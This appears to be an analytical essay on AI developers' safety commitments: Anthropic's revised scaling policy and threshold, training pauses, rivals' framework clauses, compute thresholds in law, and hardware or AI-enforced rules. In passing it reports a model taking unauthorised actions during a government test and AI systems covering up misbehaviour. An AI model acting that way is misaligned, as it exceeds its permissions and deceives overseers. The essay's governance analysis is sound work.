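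A severe penalty for crossing a threshold also gives a company a reason not to admit crossing it. Williams and Freund consider this a real drawback of Anthropic's old policy. They think an honest report that the risk is too high may be worth more than a promise to pause that Anthropic would not have kept. But they also think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted much more attention.

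If the rewrite happened because rivals were free to carry on, a shared rule that bound them too would solve the problem. But if it happened because no one could meet the standard in time, or tell when it applied, six companies that adopted the same policy would all have the same problem.

### People who had relied on the promise

The angriest critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. They said that Anthropic employees had for years described the old policy as binding, and that people had made career decisions based on that. Some had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the commitment to pause.

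Karnofsky replied that the old policy had always allowed revision and had included an exception for careless rivals, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he had already compared such policies to the first version of a software product, released early and then improved. A reader of that article in December 2024 would have expected frequent changes, but might not have guessed that the pause would be dropped.

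He also complained that people had treated the policy as a "sacred cow", which made any loosening seem dishonourable. This is a mild form of entrenchment, in which a company that could amend its policy in one board meeting may still hesitate for a year over what outsiders will think. Because no court would have enforced the promise, whatever force it had came from that hesitation.

Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection and had weakened only its commitments about the future. This fits the economics of switching costs, because a working safeguard is cheap to keep, while a promised one may be very expensive to build. It also suggests that developers who want a rule to last should get each other to build safeguards early instead of promising to build them later.

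### The threshold that Anthropic reached in November

The old policy's most demanding threshold for AI research was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Any model that reached it needed at least ASL-4 security. Version 3.0 kept a similar threshold, defined as the ability to compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 redefined it. Under the current version, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, automated research plausibly has much to do with the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

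Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compares three versions of the company's share prospectus. Eight days earlier, Anthropic was still saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. It based the new decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't identify those future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

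Anthropic removed the 2025 policy's rule eight and a half months before the event the rule was written for. Under that policy, it might have had to choose between a long pause and invoking the exception for careless rivals. It could also have argued that it had not crossed the threshold, because the old wording referred to what a model could do and Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model qualifies. Under the current policy, it must carry out its planned security research, keep and analyse logs of critical development work, assess its models' alignment, and publish reports that an outsider reviews.

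The measurements also support Karnofsky's complaint. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR used the private version to calculate a figure of 1.97. It thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards saying it had not. Under the old policy, a pause of perhaps several years could have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, and most companies would settle such a close question in their own favour.

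Version 3.4 had narrowed the threshold on 8 July, a week before METR's date. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later, which weakens the suspicion that it made the change to avoid meeting it, although the declaration was easier to make once it no longer led to a pause. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company is also considering a further change to the policy to keep humans in control of how it develops its models.

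### A delay that no rule required

Twenty days after that filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model from November to January. He said that the company wanted to improve its security and its models' alignment, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). The delay applied only to pre-training. Smaller research projects continued, while Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

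No written rule obliged Anthropic to do this. Since version 3.1, its policy has stated only that the company remains free to pause when it sees fit. It had already used that freedom in the summer, when it stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Anthropic used the pause to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had paused some of its own training for two weeks.

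Developers sometimes slow down without a rule that forces them to, and they can adjust the delay to the circumstances. The old policy would have required either no pause or one that might have lasted years. But a discretionary pause does little to reassure a rival. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause about a month after the incidents, and competitors can't slow down in response to a pause they don't know about.

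Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the November delay. Outsiders never saw the original start date and can't see when training begins, so the only evidence for the delay is Anthropic's own documents. The company had also listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October prospectus, then presented the delay in November as an act of leadership. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

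The delay does not seem to have worried investors, since Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how much restraint hurts a developer. An earlier delay may have hurt Anthropic more. Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months.

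### Clauses about rivals in other companies' policies

Several of Anthropic's competitors have also made their safeguards depend on what others do.

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

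The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would partly succeed. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, five companies are at 10, and a sixth releases a dangerous model at 4. If the five all had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to just above 4, but none could use another's drop as a reason to go below the sixth. The decline would therefore stop, but the least careful company would determine where. This is the weak-link game again, except that here every company has announced in advance that it might follow the weakest.

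The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless all the relevant companies adopt them. It adds that whether Google adopts them may depend on whether others do. Anthropic took nearly the same position a year later.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 assigns a model to the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic outcomes. A model that gave a terrorist the same help as a competitor's existing product would arguably not meet that definition, so the rule for that level would not apply and Meta would not need to relax it.

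These clauses make each company's policy easier to keep, but they also link the policies. One careless release could loosen several companies' obligations at once, even if no board voted to amend its policy. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, Williams and Freund had a related worry, that other companies that had modelled their policies on it might weaken their commitments without adding the new reports.

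### The promises made in Seoul

The closest thing to a shared rule among AI developers before 2026 was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds in it beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

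Signatories complied only partly. xAI had published only a draft framework by the Paris summit, and it took about six months to finish the final version it had promised within three. By March 2026 Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks of this kind, including Anthropic, so several signatories had apparently produced nothing comparable two years after promising to. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing detailed safety information about it. Google said it was honouring its public commitments.

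The most important companies did publish frameworks, and Williams and Freund note that such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In that respect, the Seoul commitments achieved more than might be expected, given that they carried no penalties.

The Seoul commitments are poor evidence about revision because each company sets its own thresholds. When Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause in February 2026, it did not need to ask the other signatories, and the Seoul text did not change. Anthropic could say that it still had a framework and still described intolerable risks, but a critic could answer that the promise not to develop models that posed those risks had lost its meaning. The commitments neither became locked in nor formally collapsed, but they stopped restraining Anthropic once it changed its mind.

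A shared 60-day wait would be different, because no company could redefine it alone. Anthropic's board has approved eight amendments to its policy. If each had also needed the consent of five rivals, and each rival had the 80% chance of approving assumed earlier, Anthropic could have expected fewer than three of the eight to pass. Its record shows that a single developer can easily revise its own rule, perhaps too easily, but we can't infer from it whether six developers could revise a shared one.

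### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws set compute thresholds, and these thresholds are a good test of whether fixed numbers stay in force after they stop being useful. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

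The two laws differ in who can change the number.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| **Who can change it** | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months | The state legislature |
| **Regular review** | When technology makes it necessary | Yearly recommendations from a state agency, the first due by 1 January 2027 |
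| **Exceptions** | The Commission can add models below the line, and a company can argue that a model above it is safe | None for individual models |

The European procedure is a delegated update, which is in theory much faster than an ordinary change in the law. The Commission left the figure at 10²⁵ when it issued detailed guidelines on these rules in July 2025.

The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations will cover many more models as training runs grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the lower threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed the higher one. A rule written for a handful of the most advanced systems could then apply to many ordinary products.

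Some capable models will stay below the European threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. V3 still outperformed the original 2023 version of GPT-4 on many standard tests, although the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, six times as many.

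Better algorithms account for part of this. Developers have also found ways to improve models that counting training operations measures poorly. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a model reason for longer before it answers, which uses computing power only after training. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more of its effort into the later stages of training.

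The following example shows how a threshold can become too strict and too lax at the same time. In the notes to its policy, Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Suppose legislators set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations because models become dangerous at the level of capability that this much computation now produces, and the largest training run so far used twice as much.

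| Years since the law | Largest training run | Threshold as a share of it | Operations needed for the original dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 17% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 6% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 2% | 3.7 × 10²³ |

After three years, the law covers models trained with a fiftieth of the computing power of the largest. It also misses models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, even if they are as dangerous as those it was written for. Legislators would have to multiply the threshold by 27 to cover only the leading models, or divide it by 27 to catch every model with the original capability. Everyone could agree that the threshold was out of date but disagree about whether to raise or lower it, in which case it would probably stay the same.

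Anthropic avoided part of this problem in its own policy. Version 2.2 called for full tests when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one tested. This measure accounts for better algorithms, but it is an estimate, so it is easier for a company to use in deciding when to test its own models than for a regulator to use in proving that a developer broke the law.

The US federal government abandoned its compute thresholds before they became outdated. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A rule restricting exports of models above the same threshold came out that month, and the new administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. Because a president could impose such rules without Congress, the next president could remove them just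 as easily.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that adjusts automatically. If a law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models would qualify each year through 2028. Nobody would have to vote on a new number, although regulators would need to know the size of the largest run. But the threshold could only go up, so a model with the original dangerous capability would eventually fall outside the law even though it had not become any safer.

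## Rules enforced by hardware or by AI systems

A law that sets a compute threshold relies on developers to count their operations honestly. If chips were built to stop at the threshold, a developer that wanted to break the rule would have to bypass the limit in its own chips or find other hardware, and enforcement would depend much less on inspectors noticing violations.

Such chips would also make a bad rule less likely to collapse and more likely to become locked in. When a voluntary rule is no longer worth keeping, developers can stop complying, and the agreement collapses. If chips enforced the rule, developers could get rid of it only through a procedure the chips allow.

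### What the chip would check

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that handles all data going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys inside and could also destroy the chip.

Each guarantee processor would measure its part of a training run by attaching a signed receipt to its results, recording how many operations went into them. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to a model. Their processors could add up the receipts and report only that the total was below a limit of 10²⁵. A rival would learn that the developer had complied and almost nothing else, which would ease the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. A developer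 could also prove that it had not carried out a forbidden run by showing that its receipts for permitted work accounted for the full capacity of its chips.

The chip can check what a computation is but not what it is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software vulnerabilities, which looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A chip could probably block a new model for 60 days but could not easily exempt safety research. *Resourced Authority* (2026) therefore leaves judgements about harm to a slower process outside the chip. That process issues a signed licence with a computing budget and an expiry date, and the chip enforces the budget.

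### Who signs the rules

A flexHEG chip could accept new rules only if they carried the right cryptographic signatures. Each party entitled to approve changes would hold a secret key for signing, and the chip would contain the matching public keys to check the signatures. Whoever controls the secret keys, which could be the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states, would in practice decide how the rules change.

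*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, suggests a basic version for states:

- **Changes.** All the approving states must sign a new set of rules, so each has a veto.
- **Expiry.** Each set of rules lasts for a limited time, such as three months. A chip without a valid set stops working.
- **Extensions.** A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current rules if they cannot all agree on new ones.

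Without expiry dates, an owner could keep its chips on an old, looser rule by never installing the new one. Extensions prevent one state from shutting down everyone's chips by refusing to sign a new rule. But if an extension needs too few signatures, a state could publicly approve a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for a hidden data centre.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules could only become looser. Owners would not have to fear harsher rules later, but nobody could tighten a compute limit if better algorithms made small training runs dangerous.

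### Verifying compliance or enforcing it

States could use the same hardware only to verify compliance, and they would handle any punishment themselves. This choice affects what happens when someone wants to leave the agreement and when someone finds a flaw in the chips.

| | Chips only verify | Chips also enforce |
|---|---|---|
| **A party wants to break the rule** | It can, but the others soon find out | It must first defeat the chips |
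| **The parties want to change the rule** | They agree on new terms | They agree and sign an update |
| **A party secretly finds a flaw** | It can send false reports | It can free its own chips while its rivals' stay locked |
| **The agreement ends** | Everyone can race at once | Parties need time to unlock or replace their chips |

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare the two. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth *W*, and losing is worth nothing. A race has a probability *r* of ending in catastrophe for both. If it doesn't, the side that broke the agreement wins with probability *s*. The expected value of breaking the agreement is therefore *W*(1 − *r*)*s*, and the agreement is stable as long as this is below 1. If *W* is 1.5 and *r* is 10%, *s* has to be below about 74%.

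Suppose a side that breaks a verification agreement wins 60% of the time, because its rival responds quickly. Breaking the agreement is then worth 0.81, less than keeping it, so neither side does. If a secret flaw in chips that enforce the agreement raised the violator's chance of winning to 80%, breaking it would be worth 1.08, more than keeping it. An agreement that physically prevents most violations can therefore be less stable than one that only reports them. Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable, unless a party could gain a decisive advantage before the others could react.

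In the model, losing the race is no better than catastrophe. This assumption may make restraint look more attractive than it is. If losing were worth 0.3, *s* would have to be below about 68%.

A developer could also lock its own chips under a rule for a set period, in a way that others could check. Petrie and colleagues call this a binding commitment. It would make a promise like Anthropic's 14-day wait much more credible without giving rivals any power over Anthropic's chips. But if the rule turned out to be a mistake, the company could not drop it until the period ended.

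### What engineers have built

No one has built a working flexHEG system, but Ansari (2026) rates it as technically plausible in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which assesses 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Ansari rates control by several signatories lower, as speculative, and lists as an open question what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

Some of the technology needed to enforce rules through hardware already exists. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can prove which software it is running and count its own operations. But Nvidia designed the software check to protect customers who rent chips in the cloud, and the counters to help with debugging. Neither would reliably stop an owner who tampers with the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so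 if companies started now, such chips would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Location tracking for chips is much closer to adoption. Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and report suspected diversion. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

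The act would let officials find smuggled chips but not switch them off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes. Representative Bill Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to check that it has a valid operating licence. Neither measure would enforce a rule that rival developers had agreed on.

### Five developers and four signatures

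Suppose five developers fill their data centres with chips that enforce a compute limit, and the chips accept a new limit only if four of the five sign it. Requiring more signatures makes it harder for a thief or a hostile government to rewrite the limit, but also makes useful changes harder.

Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of losing control of its key during the life of the chips and an 80% chance of approving any given worthwhile change. Suppose also that all these chances are independent.

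| Signatures required | Chance that outsiders gain enough keys to rewrite the limit | Chance that a worthwhile change passes if no one has lost a key | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 2 | 8% | 99% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 94% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 74% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 33% | 1 |

Requiring four signatures instead of three lowers the risk of a hostile rewrite by about 0.8 percentage points, but it also lowers the chance of a worthwhile change by about 20 percentage points. The fourth signature is worth requiring only if a hostile rewrite would do at least 25 times as much harm as missing one worthwhile change. If eight such changes came up during the life of the chips, the rewrite would have to be about 200 times as harmful as missing one of them.

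A captured developer can also refuse to sign, which blocks every change if five signatures are required. If four are required, the other four developers must all sign, and the chance that a worthwhile change passes falls to 41%. If three are required, the chance is still 82%.

Now suppose two of the five leave the industry and destroy their keys. Three developers remain and the chips still require four signatures, so the limit can't change even if every remaining developer wants it to. In the earlier examples of lock-in, unanimous agreement was always enough to replace a rule. What happens next depends on whether the limit expires:

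- If it never expires, it stays in force for as long as the developers use the chips.
- If it expires and an extension also takes four signatures, all the chips stop working.
- If an extension takes three, the old limit survives as long as all three remaining developers keep signing, and any one of them can shut down the others.

The departed companies might instead keep their keys, which creditors could sell if the companies went bankrupt. A remaining developer that bought both keys would control three of the five signatures. It could then block any change alone and make one with only one other company's agreement, although the design was meant to require four independent companies.

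The developers could plan for departures by letting four signatures transfer a departing company's vote to a successor. This would work only if they made the transfer before a second company left and if the chips could accept new public keys. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that builds the public keys into the chip's circuits, which makes them harder to tamper with but impossible to replace.

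The chips could instead drop any developer that had been silent for a year and require all but one of the rest to sign. If three developers remained, two signatures would be enough, and a worthwhile change would have about a 90% chance of passing. But this rule would give developers a reason to keep a rival from signing.

A frozen limit would last only until the chips wore out or became obsolete. Petrie's calculations assume that chips are used for about five years. The developers could replace them sooner if someone made unrestricted chips, but this would be enormously expensive and would leave them with no limit at all. While the limit lasted, a newcomer with unrestricted chips could overtake all three developers.

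### AI systems as judges

An AI system could apply rules that are too vague for a chip to enforce. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might one day examine a developer's detailed records and report only its conclusion. The agent could try to judge whether research was really about safety, and unlike a human inspector, it would not take the developer's trade secrets to another employer.

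If rivals trusted an AI judge to check whether safety work was finished, they would have less need for fixed waiting periods. But each developer would worry about who had trained the judge and whether someone had found a way to fool it. The developers would also have to agree on when to replace it, since a more capable model might interpret the same rule differently. This trust would be premature in 2026 because AI systems can already cover up misbehaviour, as METR warned.

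### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Some researchers think AI systems could eventually make an institution's rules last far longer than any chip. Karnofsky used this idea to argue that this century could be the most important in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he listed it among the weakest parts of his case, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it.

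Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman supplied such a report in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that long-lasting institutions would be feasible, not that they are likely or desirable. Their argument assumes that AGI is possible and that people can make it pursue the goals they choose. It has four main premises:

1. Digital storage can preserve an institution's rules without error.
2. AI systems can keep applying the rules to new cases as the founders intended.
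3. The institution can survive disasters, rebellions and rivals.
4. Powers that together dominate the world set up the institution and let it defend itself.

If all four hold, the institution could pursue its founders' aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Computers can preserve a text by comparing many copies and repairing damaged ones, but preserving its meaning is harder. The words of the 14-day limit on embryo research have survived, for example, but they don't settle what to do about an embryo model that is grown from stem cells and has no obvious first day.

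Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could supplement its written rules by keeping AI systems that understand what the founders wanted, or even detailed computer simulations of the founders' brains, and consulting them about new cases. However, founders often disagree, and may have had no view on a technology they never imagined. The AI systems or simulations would have to keep learning to understand such a technology, and their goals may change as they learn.

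The institution could restart its interpreters from saved copies and have them check each other. If three interpreters each made mistakes in 1% of cases independently, a majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to share the same misunderstandings. If they always erred together, the majority would be wrong as often as a single interpreter, 1% of the time.

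The third premise requires a very low risk of destruction. An institution with a one in 1,000 chance of being destroyed each year has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an average annual risk below about one in 1.4 million. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could survive natural disasters by spreading copies widely, and internal revolts by relying on loyal AI systems. An institution with no serious rivals would also face little danger of conquest, though a hostile alien civilisation could still destroy it. A pact between a few companies would not have these protections, and a government could dissolve it.

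The fourth premise may be the hardest to satisfy, because the powers that set up the institution would give up the ability to change their minds. States already bargain harder over lasting agreements, and this one might never end. Petrie and colleagues expect resistance even to internationally binding rules on chips, which states could see as violating their sovereignty. A country that feared losing the race completely might still accept permanent rules if they guaranteed it a share of the gains. States could also hand over control gradually, without ever deciding to make the handover permanent.

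States could make the decision to give AI systems enforcement power less frightening by adding a sunset clause, which would require the systems to give up that power at the end of each term unless the states renewed it.
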